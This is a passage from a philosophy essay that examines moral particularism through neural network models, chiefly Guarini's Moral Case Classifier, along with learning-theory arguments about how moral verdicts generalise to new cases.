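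Neither side counts the catalogue as a principle. Jackson, Pettit and Smith also need something more compact, because a person could not learn the catalogue from a finite sample of its entries. A network's weights can be compact enough. For twenty yes/no features, the catalogue has over a million entries, but a network with twenty inputs, ten hidden units and one output has only 221 weights and constants. If such a network classified new cases well, that would be good evidence for a pattern in the weak sense.

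But nobody could use the 221 numbers as a premise. In Guarini's terms, the weights are not surveyable. A woman deciding whether to return a borrowed book could work through them with a calculator and reach a verdict, but she would be consulting the network, much as she might ask a friend, and would not learn what counted for or against returning the book.

A generalist could reply that the network has principles tacitly, just as speakers follow rules of grammar they cannot state. The comparison with grammar is persuasive because linguists can state many of those rules and check them against what speakers accept. To support the same claim about a network, someone would have to find statements that are much shorter than the weights and still predict its verdicts on new cases. The network computes a function, but that does not guarantee that such statements exist.

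Even if a network's verdicts are accurate, its weights may also fail to explain why actions are right or wrong. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson (2008) make a similar point about prediction in their review of *Reliable Reasoning*, a book on learning theory by Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni. A learner could predict lung cancer quite accurately from nicotine stains on people's clothes, but washing everyone's clothes would not prevent any cancer. Similarly, a network might learn that killings by people in uniform are usually permissible, because many of those in the training cases were acts of lawful defence. Its verdicts would be right as long as new cases resembled the old ones, but the uniform would not be what made the killings permissible.

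So the rejoinder succeeds only against a particularist who denies that there is any learnable pattern. Dancy's main claim is that moral thought and judgment do not depend on a supply of principles, and a good judge whose knowledge consisted of weights too complex for anyone to survey would fit that claim. To refute it, generalists need to show that good judgment depends on something a person could state and reason with. Those who think principles explain why actions are right need a separate argument, since a network could classify every action correctly while the explanation remained unknown.

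The appeal to networks creates a problem for particularists. Selim Berker argued in 2007 that they must deny that any finite statement captures how reasons combine into a verdict. He thought this left them without a clear idea of what it means for something to count in favour of an action. But the weights of a network are a finite statement of how features determine a verdict. If particularists treat a successful network as a model of good judgment, they can hardly deny that such a statement is possible. They could instead claim only that the statement may be useless to anyone trying to decide what to do, which seems to me more defensible.

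### What a wise person would have to know

In 2006, McKeever and Ridge, who had argued that holism leaves room for principles, made a more demanding argument from learning. A practically wise person can reliably judge a wide range of new situations, but her mind is as limited as anyone else's. They concluded that only a manageable number of features can ever be reasons, and that only a manageable number of enablers and disablers can affect them. Someone could then, in principle, list them all. Unlike Jackson, Pettit and Smith, they argued for principles that a person could use.

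In his later article, Tsu tests this on promises. A promise counts in favour of doing what was promised, unless it was coerced. But a coerced promise still counts if the coercion was meant to stop the promiser from harming innocent people. A promise to kill a friend's enemy or strangle a neighbour's cat does not count. The exception "unless the promised act is immoral" covers both of those, but not a promise that the person who received it has asked the promiser not to keep. Tsu doubts that the list of exceptions would stay manageable once every other principle had its own.

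His examples do not establish this. He tries several times to break the principle about promises and finds exceptions for coercion, immoral content, release by the other person and a few oddities, such as foolish promises to oneself. A person could learn a list of that length. It is still an open question how many principles there would be and how long their lists of exceptions would grow, and a handful of examples cannot settle it either way.

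According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schroeder objects that McKeever and Ridge assume too much about how far practical wisdom extends, and Leibowitz holds that it is a wide-ranging skill that can still fail in utterly novel circumstances. Leibowitz's view is plausible, since experienced people do make mistakes in situations unlike any they have dealt with. If wisdom has such limits, it gives less reason to think that a complete set of principles lies behind it.

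### Judging a new case without first accepting a rule

Training fixes a network's output for every possible case before any new case comes up. If a person's brain worked the same way, one might say she had tacitly accepted a general principle she could not express. Harman (2005), in *Moral particularism and transduction*, asked whether someone could be justified in a moral judgment without accepting, even tacitly, a principle that has no exceptions.

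He based his answer on statistical learning theory, which studies how well a learner can expect to do on new cases after seeing a sample. Vladimir Vapnik, one of its founders, distinguished induction from transduction. In induction, the learner uses the labelled cases to choose a rule for all possible cases, then applies it to the new ones. In transduction, she goes straight from the labelled cases to verdicts on the new cases she has to judge. Vapnik thought that a learner with limited information should not solve a harder problem on the way to an easier one, and choosing a rule for every possible case means settling many cases she doesn't need to judge.

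Suppose a doctor wants to know which gifts from patients she may keep. A colleague she trusts has told her that a £10 gift is acceptable and a £100 gift is not. She assumes there is a limit somewhere in between. Four more gifts then arrive, worth £20, £30, £45 and £60. If she reasons inductively, she might set the limit halfway between £10 and £100, at £55, and return only the £60 gift.

If she reasons transductively, she only has to divide the four gifts into those she keeps and those she returns, without setting a limit. If there is a single limit, she can divide them in five ways, from returning all of them to keeping all of them. One method is to choose the division with the widest gap between the acceptable gifts and the unacceptable ones, including the two her colleague judged. The widest gap is the £40 between £60 and £100, so she keeps all four gifts.

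The methods give different answers about the £60 gift because the transductive one also uses the values of the gifts that have arrived. This helps if patients tend to avoid gifts close to the limit, because a wide gap between values is then a clue to where the limit lies. Otherwise the gap is an accident, and she can learn nothing about the limit from it.

If the four gifts had been worth £60, £70, £80 and £90, the widest gap would have been between £10 and £60, and she would have returned all of them. It would be strange if the other patients' gifts could make it wrong to keep the £60 one. Transduction therefore makes sense as a way to find out which actions are right, but not as an account of what makes them right.

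The doctor also relies on the general assumption that a higher value never makes a gift more acceptable. Without it, she could divide the four gifts in 16 ways, and her colleague's two verdicts would give her no reason to prefer any of them. This assumption is close to a weak contributory standard, so someone can reason transductively and still rely on the kind of general tendencies Dancy rejects.

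Harman drew a more limited conclusion. Learning theory shows that transduction can be more effective than reasoning through a general rule, so it can be reasonable, and he held that this also applies to moral judgments. That counts against the view that every justified moral judgment rests on an exceptionless principle, but Ross, who was not a particularist in Dancy's sense, had also rejected that view.

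Harman thought it a difficult empirical question whether people use transduction. One sign would be that people judged a case differently when they had different unjudged cases in front of them. But this could also happen for other reasons, such as a £60 gift seeming large next to a £20 one.

### What learning theory guarantees

Learning theory also makes the third step of Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument more precise. As Kelly and Mayo-Wilson explain, a set of rules shatters a group of cases if, for every way of labelling those cases, some rule in the set produces those labels. The size of the largest group that a set of rules can shatter is its VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. The doctor's possible limits can label a single gift either way, but they cannot shatter two gifts of different values, because no limit allows the more expensive gift and forbids the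 cheaper one. Her set of rules therefore has a VC dimension of 1.

For rules about twenty yes/no features, the VC dimension equals the number of coefficients in the formula. It is 21 for additive rules, 211 if every pair of features may interact, and over a million if every combination may.

Suppose a learner picks the rule in her set that makes the fewest errors on her labelled cases. If the set's VC dimension is finite, she can calculate how many cases she needs for this rule to be very likely to do almost as well on new cases as the best rule in the set. If it is infinite, no number of cases gives her that assurance. If her set contains every possible rule for twenty features, its VC dimension is finite but so large that no realistic sample would be enough.

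Jackson, Pettit and Smith were therefore right that a learner cannot treat every assignment of verdicts as equally likely and still learn from a small sample. But the theory doesn't require a feature to count in the same direction in every case. One example is the patient who needs exactly one dose of a drug from two nurses, Ana and Noor. A learner who considers only the rule "exactly one nurse gives a dose" and its opposite can choose between them from one labelled case. Under both rules, whether Ana's dose counts for or against the treatment depends on what Noor does, so a restriction on the possible rules can be holistic and still make learning possible.

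She also need not settle on one set of rules in advance. She can use a method Vapnik called structural risk minimisation, ordering sets of rules by VC dimension, perhaps with additive rules first and rules with interacting pairs next. She then balances the errors a rule makes on her sample against the flexibility of the set it comes from. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson stress that this can lead her to choose a rule she knows to be false, because with few cases a simpler rule often predicts better than one of the correct form. If an additive rule best predicted people's moral verdicts in a small sample, that would be only weak evidence that their reasons were additive.

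Kelly and Mayo-Wilson's main complaint about *Reliable Reasoning* is that Harman and Kulkarni extend a theory of prediction to questions about which theories are true. Harman and Kulkarni suggest, for instance, that the theory of prediction may give people a reason to think they are not brains in vats, kept alive by scientists who feed them false experiences. But the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis can predict the same experiences as the ordinary view of the world, so predictive accuracy cannot be used to choose between them. The atomist's and holist's formulas for the borrowed book raise the same difficulty because they predict the same verdicts.

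The guarantees also depend on the assumptions that a teacher labels the sample correctly and that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, with each kind of case as likely as before. Someone who learned about privacy when letters and telephones were the main ways of communicating would have no such guarantee for her judgments about social media. McKeever and Ridge's wise person is supposed to be reliable in such situations, but learning theory does not explain how she could be, whether or not she has principles.

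## 2005 to 2013: Guarini's networks and what was found inside them

Guarini, of the University of Windsor in Canada, set out to test Dancy's suggestion about networks and presented his first attempts in 2005. He explained in *Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics* (2011) that he wanted to understand how people reason about ethics, not build machines that behave well. Several colleagues told him this was not philosophy. He answered that anyone who says people can learn right from wrong without generalities is making a claim about how minds work, so experiments can bear on it.

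### The first network

Guarini presented his early results at a symposium on machine ethics and returned to them in a 2006 article. His method was unusual in that field. According to *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, by a researcher whose paper the organisers had rejected, every other paper at the symposium that discussed implementation relied on logic.

Wallach (2007) briefly describes the experiment in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*. Guarini trained the network on 22 cases, including "Jack kills Jill, innocent lives are saved", which he labelled permissible, and one in which Jack kills Jill and makes lots of money, which he labelled impermissible. He then ran 38 more cases. Wallach reports that the network was "relatively good" at classifying them but gives no figure.

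The network could also acquire a bias about sex. Guarini usually included each case in two versions, one in which Jack acts and one in which Jill does. Without this matching, the network might judge the same action differently depending on who did it. Suppose that in the training set Jill kills only for money and Jack kills only to save lives. Lowering the score whenever Jill acts then reduces the error just as well as lowering it whenever someone acts for money, and training will probably do some of both, even though nobody labelled a case impermissible because a woman acted. Wallach left open whether larger samples would remove such biases. These biases matter to the dispute about reasons because a tendency inside a network may only reflect which cases the experimenter chose.

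Wallach adds that the network showed no aptitude for the "reassembly" of cases, by which he probably meant reclassification, a word in the title of Guarini's 2006 article. The network could not derive a principle from its cases or give a rationale for a verdict. A person who doubts her verdict can compare the case with a contrasting one and change her mind, but the network cannot revise a verdict unless the experimenter retrains it. Guarini thought a fuller artificial moral agent would need to give grounds for its verdicts. Particularists should want this as much as generalists do, because Dancy, who rejects principles, still expects a competent judge to see what counts for and against an action.

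### The Moral Case Classifier

Guarini's later network, the Moral Case Classifier (MCC), processes a case one phrase at a time, starting with the agent, followed by the action, the person affected, and then any motives and consequences (Guarini 2013, *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*). The only people in the cases are Jack and Jill, and the only actions are killing and allowing to die. There are six motives, such as revenge, and eight consequences, such as saving the lives of many innocents.

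Each of these 18 phrases has its own pattern of numbers across eight input units. The 24 hidden units receive this pattern and a copy of their own activity from the previous step, stored in 24 context units. When "in self-defence" arrives, the hidden units can therefore combine it with what remains of "Jill kills Jack". After the last phrase, the single output unit should output 1 for a permissible action and −1 for an impermissible one.

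This design, the simple recurrent network, comes from a 1990 paper by Elman. *Graded State Machines* (Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, 1991) showed how much information such a network can carry forward from earlier inputs. Trained on strings of symbols from a simple artificial grammar, the network could learn to recognise the grammar's strings perfectly.

Guarini tried two ways of training the MCC. In straight training, the target output is 0 until the network has read the whole case, and then 1 or −1. In subcase training, the network also has to classify the case as it reads. For "Jill kills Jack in self-defence", the target might change to −1 after "Jill kills Jack" and then to 1 after "in self-defence". Some networks that could not learn the cases by straight training learned them by subcase training, and where both methods worked, subcase training was always faster.

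A likely reason is that straight training gives no useful error until the case is over, so a mistake that appears several phrases after "kills" does little to correct the weights that handled that word. Subcase training supplies an error sooner and teaches simple cases alongside complex ones. Guarini thinks this mixture helps explain how the hidden layer becomes organised. Eisenhart, at the University of Georgia, found something similar with a network that learned to work out the roles of words in English sentences. A version whose training signal changed over time learned faster and more completely, but it also had extra connections and an extra layer, so the signal may not fully explain the improvement.

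When a network processes phrases in sequence, their order can affect its verdict, although nobody thinks that the order in which someone hears the facts is a moral reason. *Order Effects, Moral Cognition, and Intelligence* (Guarini and Benko, 2016) compared a network with such order effects to one without them. The first had advantages in learning and in coping with noise, so a mechanism that produces an unwanted effect may still be worth having.

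The simulations that Guarini described in 2013 used 59 training cases and 267 test cases. Neither of his accounts from that year gives the network's accuracy on the test cases. He does report how it classified 66 test cases, about a quarter of the set, in which someone gains freedom from an imposed burden, and all of these classifications agree with its training. He also reports that the hidden layer separated the permissible cases from the impermissible ones across all 326 training and test cases. This suggests that the network made few or no errors, provided that he identified the permissible cases by his own labels and not by the network's classifications.

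### Inside the hidden layer

The MCC's state space has 24 dimensions, one for each hidden unit. Guarini used principal component analysis to see how the cases were arranged in it. This method rotates the axes so that the first follows the direction in which the cases are most spread out, the second follows the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. He then drew each case as a coloured cone whose position, size, tilt and colours showed its values on the first 14 components.

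The first component separated all the permissible cases from all the impermissible ones, with zero as the boundary. Within each group, cases generally lay further toward the impermissible end if they had more features such as killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents, and further toward the permissible end if they had more features such as self-defence, freedom from an imposed burden and the relief of extreme suffering. Other components grouped the cases differently. On the fifth, permissible cases scored high if they involved freedom from a burden or saving many innocents, and higher still if they involved both.

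The network had received no information about which cases were alike. Guarini compares this with the way children learn to recognise similar cases, although adults seldom explain which cases are alike. He suggests that a sense of similarity may be a by-product of learning to classify.

The split at zero is unsurprising. The output unit only takes a weighted sum of the hidden values, so training has to move the two classes to opposite sides of some boundary in the hidden layer. A network that had learned the rule about the two nurses would also have such a boundary, even though under that rule a dose doesn't always push the verdict in the same direction.

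The pattern within each side is better evidence for constant directions. In the nurses' network, adding a dose would move some cases toward "yes" and others toward "no", but in the MCC, adding a killing reliably moved a case toward the impermissible end. Guarini concludes that contributory standards are implicit in the network's weights. A further system would have to extract them before anyone could state or argue about them, and it could make mistakes. He thinks this may be why an example can surprise people about their own moral views. His evidence would be stronger if he had counted the exceptions. He says the pattern holds "in general", which allows for some, and a few would be enough to support holism about a feature.

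### A killing that resembled permissible cases

One killing case interested Guarini because of Judith Thomson's 1971 violinist analogy. In Thomson's example, kidnappers connect you to a violinist who needs your kidneys for nine months to stay alive. Thomson argued that if you may disconnect yourself, a woman may end a pregnancy that resulted from rape, because in both cases someone has used force to make one life depend on another. Some people object that disconnecting yourself only allows the violinist to die, whereas abortion kills. Guarini trained the MCC to classify cases as these people do. Allowing someone to die was permissible when it brought freedom from an imposed burden, but killing someone was impermissible even then.

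Thomson's comparison has persuaded some people who began with that view. Guarini wanted to explain how these people could classify two cases differently and still find them similar, so he looked at where the network had placed a case meant to resemble a very difficult pregnancy after rape. In this case, Jill kills Jack to escape an imposed burden, and the killing frees her from being bedridden for nine months and from an invasion of privacy. The network classified the killing as impermissible.

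Guarini compared the pregnancy case with each class using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely a class is spread. On a single axis, this is the distance from the class mean divided by the class's standard deviation. With several axes, the squared distance is (x − m)ᵀS⁻¹(x − m), where x is the case, m is the class mean, and S is the class's covariance matrix. By this measure, the pregnancy case was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones.

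An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that on one axis the permissible cases have a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 5, while the impermissible cases have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1. A case at 2 is on the impermissible side of zero, 8 units from the permissible mean and 4 from the impermissible one. But its Mahalanobis distances are 8/5 = 1.6 and 4/1 = 4, so it counts as closer to the permissible cases. This result depends partly on the permissible cases being more varied, which is not a fact about the case being classified.

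Guarini chose the Mahalanobis distance because ordinary distance can give odd results when a class is stretched in one direction. He knew of no research on which measure best fits people's judgments of moral similarity, and he was willing to adopt another. A further difficulty in 24 dimensions is that the Mahalanobis distance magnifies small displacements in directions where a class hardly varies, even if those directions make almost no difference to the output.

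If people's sense of similarity worked in this way, someone could judge an abortion impermissible even though it lay closer to cases she permits than to cases she forbids. This might also explain why she would reason from the violinist to the pregnancy and not the other way round, since only her verdict on the pregnancy conflicts with the case's location. Arthur Markman and Dedre Gentner had objected that a single distance, as used in such models, cannot show in what respects two things are alike. Guarini replied that the separate components can show this, because features such as self-defence and freedom from a burden appear on different components.

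### Guarini's explanation

Guarini considered three ways in which killing and freedom from a burden might combine:

- Killing counts toward permissibility, and freedom counts toward impermissibility.
- Killing counts toward impermissibility, and freedom counts toward permissibility.
- They count only together, as an indivisible whole.

He then tested the two features separately. For "Jack kills Jill" with no motive or consequence, the output was "impermissible", so killing did not seem to count toward permissibility. To test freedom without killing, he replaced the action with a pattern that had not appeared in training, as a sort of blank. For "Jill _____ Jack and freedom from imposed burden results", the output was "permissible". He took the tests to support opposite directions, with killing toward impermissibility and freedom toward permissibility. Since the network classified the combination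 as impermissible, killing would have to outweigh freedom. (At this point his article gives the verdict on the combination as permissible, but this must be a slip, because elsewhere it reports that all such cases came out impermissible.)

Both tests have possible flaws. Guarini says that he never directly trained the network on cases like "Jack kills Jill", but under subcase training it may have had to classify those three phrases on the way to longer cases. The new pattern used as a blank may not be neutral, because it still passes through the weights and may push the output one way, especially if it resembles the pattern for "allows to die". Some resemblance among the patterns is unavoidable, because at most eight patterns on eight units can all be at right angles to one another, and the MCC has 18. Guarini could have checked whether the blank was neutral by running "Jill _____ Jack" with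 no consequence, and by trying several different blanks.

That extra run would also have let him measure the interaction. He could have taken the total reaching the output unit for killing with freedom, subtracted the totals for killing alone and for freedom alone, and added the total for neither. A result of zero would mean that the two contributions are additive. Guarini reports only the verdicts and says he had not done enough analysis to tell whether features in the network amplify or attenuate one another.

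Guarini still had to explain why the network classified a case as impermissible when it lay closer to the permissible cases. He proposed that throughout the network killing always counts against permissibility and freedom always counts for it, but that the amounts they contribute differ between layers. Suppose that killing contributes −2 at the hidden layer and freedom contributes 3. The total is 1, so the case leans toward permissibility. If the weights leading to the output change these contributions to −3 and 2, the total is −1 and the network classifies the case as impermissible. The numbers are invented, but they show how a weak contributory standard could fit both results.

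A simpler explanation is that the pregnancy case could have been impermissible along the one direction in the hidden space that determines the verdict, while resembling the permissible cases in many other ways. The output unit responds only to a case's position along that direction, but the Mahalanobis distance can depend on all 24 dimensions. The case already lay on the impermissible side of the first component in the hidden layer. On this explanation, the contribution of killing would not have to change between the layers.

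Guarini also argues against treating killing to gain freedom as an indivisible whole. If it counted only as a unit, it would be a mystery why killing moves cases one way along the first component and freedom moves them the other way, and why this killing lies closer to the permissible cases than to other impermissible ones, such as killing for money or revenge. Freedom from a burden did not appear more often in permissible cases, an objection he considers. Four training cases combined it with killing, and the network classified them all as impermissible. Another four combined it with allowing to die, and the network classified them all as permissible. The test set contained 33 cases of each kind, with the same results.

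These counts do not fully answer the objection, because the pregnancy case also mentions being bedridden and an invasion of privacy. In his other account of the same year, Guarini attributes the case's location to the many training cases that contained its three phrases about freedom, and the network classified many of those cases as permissible. So the frequency of those phrases may have mattered after all.

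Guarini responds to the charge that his choice of measure was arbitrary by arguing that a different measure might change which cases count as similar, but a holist would still have to explain similarity without mentioning what single features contribute. This is a fair defence of contributory standards in general, but not of his explanation of the pregnancy case. If another measure placed that case closer to the impermissible ones, its location would not conflict with its verdict, and he would have no conflict to explain by appeal to the two layers.

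The argument against the indivisible whole is still fairly persuasive, mainly because of the regular movements along the first component. But the indivisible whole is a very strong form of holism, and Dancy's position does not require it. Someone can accept that killing makes its own contribution in one case and deny that it must count in the same direction in another.

### How much of the structure came from the data

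Guarini chose both the phrases and the labels, and these choices may account for the tendencies he found. The verdicts he describes all fit a formula in which each feature of a case makes a fixed contribution. Killing can contribute −4 and allowing to die 0. Money and revenge can contribute −1 each, each phrase about freedom 1, and self-defence, defending the innocent and saving many innocents 5 each.

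| Case | Verdict | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jill kills Jack to make money | Impermissible | −4 − 1 = −5 |
| Jack allows Jill to die out of revenge | Impermissible | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Jill kills Jack in self-defence and to defend the innocent; many innocents are saved | Permissible | −4 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 11 |
| One person kills another; freedom from an imposed burden results | Impermissible | −4 + 1 = −3 |
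| One person allows another to die; freedom from an imposed burden results | Permissible | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| The pregnancy case, with three phrases about freedom | Impermissible | −4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = −1 |

A perceptron could apply this formula if each phrase had its own input. Some of Guarini's full set of labels may not fit the formula, but a network trained mostly on labels like these would probably acquire tendencies with constant directions. We can infer little from that about whether a network would need such tendencies to learn labels with a different pattern. The formula also puts the pregnancy case nearer to the boundary than the other two impermissible killings, because more features count in its favour. So the strong conception of contributory standards might explain the case about as well as the weak one.

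A better test of Dancy's suggestion would use training cases where the same feature counts for an act in some and against it in others. For example, lying might count against an act in a business deal but in favour of it when bluffing in a game. The experimenter could then check whether the network judged new lies correctly. A few such features would be compatible with Guarini's view. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), he allows that someone might think allowing to die counts one way in some circumstances and the other way in others, and might state this in more than one contributory principle. The list of circumstances would count against his view only if it were too long to survey.

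The size of the training set also favours a simple pattern. If the choice between killing and allowing to die is one yes/no feature, and each of the 14 motives and consequences is another, an additive formula has 16 numbers to estimate. Fifty-nine cases might be enough to estimate them fairly well. Allowing every pair of features to interact raises the total to 121, more than the number of whole cases.

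The MCC has more adjustable numbers than either formula. If every context unit connects to every hidden unit, it has 8 × 24 + 24 × 24 + 24 × 1 = 792 weights. Guarini describes the context units as connected one-to-one with the hidden units. If this is true in both directions, the network has only about 240 weights, still four times the number of training cases. Subcase training supplies some extra labels, but the network probably had enough weights to store its training cases without learning anything general. Any evidence that it learned more has to come from the test cases.

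The strength of that evidence depends on how much the test cases differed from the training cases. Both sets were built from the same few phrases, and some test cases may have differed from a training case only by swapping Jack and Jill. *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy* illustrates the same problem in programs that judge moral dilemmas by comparing them with earlier ones. Every technique in that work was likely to find the correct answer if the training set contained even one matching case.

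It would help to know how many phrases separated each test case from the nearest training case, and how well a perceptron with one input for each phrase did on the same 267 cases. If the perceptron did as well as the MCC, the cases would provide no evidence that any reasons interacted. Guarini could not train the MCC reliably with fewer than 24 hidden units, but this may only be because keeping track of a sequence is difficult.

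The experiment shows that a network can acquire general tendencies without being given a principle. Particularists therefore cannot assume that a judge who learned only from cases has no generalities to apply. But one network with such tendencies does not show that every successful network must have them.

Guarini calls the MCC crude and toy-like, and he says elsewhere that a network of 57 units is not a plausible model of the brain. He defends simple models because they are clear enough to criticise in detail. He compares them with medical trials, in which researchers discovered placebo effects and their own biases and used those discoveries to design better trials. The comparison seems apt, since a perceptron trained on his cases would be an easy next experiment.

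### Features a judge has to infer

Guarini gave the MCC every feature it needed, but he recognised that people often have to find the relevant features themselves. Suppose Jack rapes Jill and Huey enslaves Dewey. The descriptions share no action or person, so the MCC would have no obvious basis for treating the cases as similar. A person might see that both actions violate someone's autonomy, the ability to live a self-directed life, although neither description mentions it.

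Guarini suggests that a second system could infer such features and add them to the description. This might work if the MCC had already learned from cases that mentioned autonomy. If not, someone would have to redescribe the relevant training cases and retrain the network. Guarini doubts that people learn this way, because a new concept can suddenly change how a person sees many cases. A little further training on a few new cases might be enough, but he stresses the "might". Running one system after the other is also a problem, because whether someone sees a violation of autonomy may depend partly on whether she already thinks the action is wrong. The classifier might therefore have to influence the system that supplies its inputs. Guarini concludes that one small network cannot do all of this, but that several networks working together might.

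Classifiers that read ordinary sentences also depend heavily on how a case is worded. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, tested classifiers trained on the Moral Stories dataset. Changing three to five words in a description could reduce their accuracy to as low as 51 per cent.

Guarini's coding of the cases also limits what the MCC can show about holism, because the coding may already take context into account. Being connected to a violinist is an imposed burden if someone kidnapped you, but not if you volunteered. If the input were "connected to a violinist", its contribution to the permissibility of disconnecting yourself could depend on whether you had agreed. Once the experimenter has coded the connection as an imposed burden, its contribution can be the same in every case. Atomists and holists can each describe that coding step in their own terms, and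 the MCC cannot show which description is right, because its inputs start with "imposed burden" rather than the facts that make a burden imposed.

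## 2007 to 2013: The argument that judgment without general tendencies is a lookup table

In the second half of his 2013 article, Guarini argued that no learner could judge new cases without general tendencies like those his network had acquired. If no feature of an action tended to count one way, he held, a learner would have to store the verdict on every case separately and would have nothing to apply to a new one. This argument does not depend on the results from his network, and if it is sound, it applies to people as well.

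### A network with exceptions nobody could list

Guarini asks the reader to imagine that many features contribute to moral verdicts. Each feature has a list of enablers and disablers, and another of amplifiers and attenuators, both too long for anyone to use in reasoning. Someone nevertheless trains a network that classifies the cases. The network sounds like the judge Dancy had in mind, who copes with every change of context without any principle she could state.

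Guarini denies that even this network would establish what Dancy calls extreme holism, the claim that "no feature is a reason except in context". Each feature might still make a contribution of its own, subject to a very long list of conditions. Suppose that having promised is one of twenty yes/no features. The other nineteen can combine in 524,288 ways. If a promise counts in favour of keeping it in all but 40,000 of these, the list of exceptions is too long for anyone to use, but the promise still counts in favour in about 92 per cent of the combinations. A learner who expected promises to count in favour would usually be right, unless the exceptional combinations came up unusually often.

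So a feature can have a strong tendency and also have more exceptions than anyone could list. The network's success would show that someone can master such exceptions, but not that the tendencies are missing, which an extreme holist has to show.

### From atomism to ultra holism

Guarini arranges views about reasons by how much one feature's contribution depends on the other features present. He calls this dependence nonlocality. Dancy had distinguished moderate from extreme holism, and Guarini adds a still stronger view, ultra holism. The main positions differ in what they imply about killing:

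| Position | What killing contributes | What a judge can carry from old cases to new ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple atomism | The same amount against every action | The direction and the amount |
| Weak contributory standard | A varying amount against the action, unless a condition on a usable list disables it | The direction and the list of conditions |
| Moderate holism | Something against the action by default, though the context can cancel or reverse this in ways nobody can list | The default direction |
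| Extreme holism | Something for or against the action in each case, with no default | No direction |
| Ultra holism | Nothing by itself, because only the whole case counts | Nothing about killing |

Guarini uses "holism" more narrowly than most writers in the debate do. A standard with disablers allows a feature to be a reason in one case and no reason in another, which is enough for holism on the usual definition. He calls such a standard nonlocal and reserves "holism" for views that go further.

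For an ultra holist, killing to gain freedom from a burden counts as a single unit, and neither the killing nor the freedom contributes anything separately. Guarini had already argued that this view fits his network badly. He now adds that learning such cases could not help anyone judge new ones. People compare cases by which features they share and which they don't. If the features contribute nothing separately, a new case is no more like one known case than another.

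In a state space, all the cases would then have to be equally far apart, like the three corners of an equilateral triangle. A fourth point would need a third dimension, and each further point would need one more. The 24 dimensions of Guarini's network would have room for only 25 such cases. Someone who had learned them would find a new case equally far from all of them and would have no reason to follow one verdict over another. This is a good argument against ultra holism, but Dancy himself holds a much weaker view.

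### Carrying two features into a new case

An extreme holist accepts that features can make separate contributions within a case. For example, the killing an action involves might count against it while the freedom it brings counts in its favour. She denies only that either feature counts for or against an action by default, outside that case.

Guarini tests this view with a learner who knows two cases, one with features 1 and 2 and the other with features 2, 3 and 4. She then has to judge a case with features 1 and 4. For example, the first case might be breaking a promise to save a life, and the second telling a lie that saves a life and spares a friend embarrassment. The new case would then be breaking a promise to spare a friend embarrassment.

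The natural way to judge the new case is to recall that breaking the promise counted against the first action and that sparing the friend counted in favour of the second, and then to weigh the two. An extreme holist can't explain the learner's judgment this way, because she thinks that how breaking a promise counted in the first case is no guide to how it will count in any other.

The holist might reply that the learner sees that both features play the same parts in the new case as before. Guarini answers that this ability is what needs explaining if the learner brings no tendencies to the new case. The holist might also say that the learner compares the new case as a whole with the old ones. But Guarini thinks that the similarity of two cases depends on which of their features count for and against the action. Anyone who judges a new case by its similarity to old ones is therefore applying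 what she learned from the old cases about which features count for and against.

The extreme holist therefore faces a dilemma. If a learner can infer anything about new cases from the directions of features in old ones, those features have default directions, and the view has become moderate holism. If she can infer nothing, she must store every case separately. She is then a lookup table, with no verdict on any case she has not stored.

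Guarini thinks Dancy knew of this danger and introduced default reasons partly because of it. If the dilemma works, it shows that particularists need something like his defaults, so it does not refute Dancy.

### What else a learner could carry over

The dilemma holds for a learner with no expectations at all, as results in learning theory confirm. But a learner's expectations don't have to be about whether a single feature counts for or against. In the rule about the two nurses, neither nurse's dose counts for or against by default, yet someone who expects a rule of that form can learn it. Researchers have since trained networks on much larger rules of this kind.

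Comparing whole cases need not involve directions either, because the learner could count the features on which two cases differ. Breaking a promise to spare a friend embarrassment differs in two features from breaking a promise to save a life, and in three from the lie that saves a life and spares embarrassment. She would therefore copy the verdict on the broken promise that saved a life, presumably that it was permissible.

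This method gives an answer for every possible case, so it is not a lookup table, but it is a poor way to judge. The first action was probably permissible because it saved a life, and the new one saves nobody. The learner would do better if she knew what each feature had contributed, as Guarini recommends.

So a learner can generalise without default directions, a possibility the dilemma leaves out. The dilemma still requires the extreme holist to explain what a moral learner takes from old cases, if not default directions, and why that should lead to good verdicts on new ones.

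### When the list of conditions is too long

Guarini prefers weak contributory standards, which need a usable list of disablers but not of amplifiers. An ordinary promise shows why.

Suppose a woman has promised to help her brother move house. Many circumstances might make the promise weigh more, such as his bad back, the van he has hired for one day only, or the last time she let him down. She can know that the promise counts in favour of going without being able to list them all. But there may also be disablers, which stop the promise from counting, such as his having lied about the date to get her to agree. If she can't list those, she may not know whether the promise counts at all. She could then say only that promises sometimes count in favour of keeping them and sometimes don't, which gives her little to reason with.

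Guarini allows that in such a case there could still be a true general statement that completely describes when promises count in favour, even if it ran to many volumes. He calls this a contributory principle, and reserves "standard" for something people can use to guide their reasoning or conduct. A particularist who denies that there are standards may therefore be right even if there is a true contributory principle that people cannot use.

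The contrast between the two lists is sound, but omitting amplifiers matters more than it suggests. If the woman's child falls ill on the day of the move, she has a reason to go and a reason to stay. To decide between them, she needs some idea of how much each weighs, which the amplifiers and attenuators determine. A weak standard that omits them gives her a premise to reason from, but she will often have to use her own judgment to weigh the reasons, as particularists would expect.

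### Testing a feature by itself

Philosophers who believe in contributory standards often decide whether a feature, such as a broken promise, counts for or against an action by asking how it would count if it were the only relevant fact. Dancy objects that this question makes no sense. If circumstances beyond someone's control make it impossible to keep a promise, breaking it does not count against her, so whether she could have kept it is also relevant. Setting aside every other relevant fact means setting this one aside too, which leaves the question without an answer.

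Guarini had accepted this objection in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* and proposed a modified test. It removes only the other features that contribute to the verdict and keeps the enablers and disablers of the feature being tested. To find the direction of killing, for example, one sets aside any lying or promise-breaking but keeps any fact that might stop the killing from counting.

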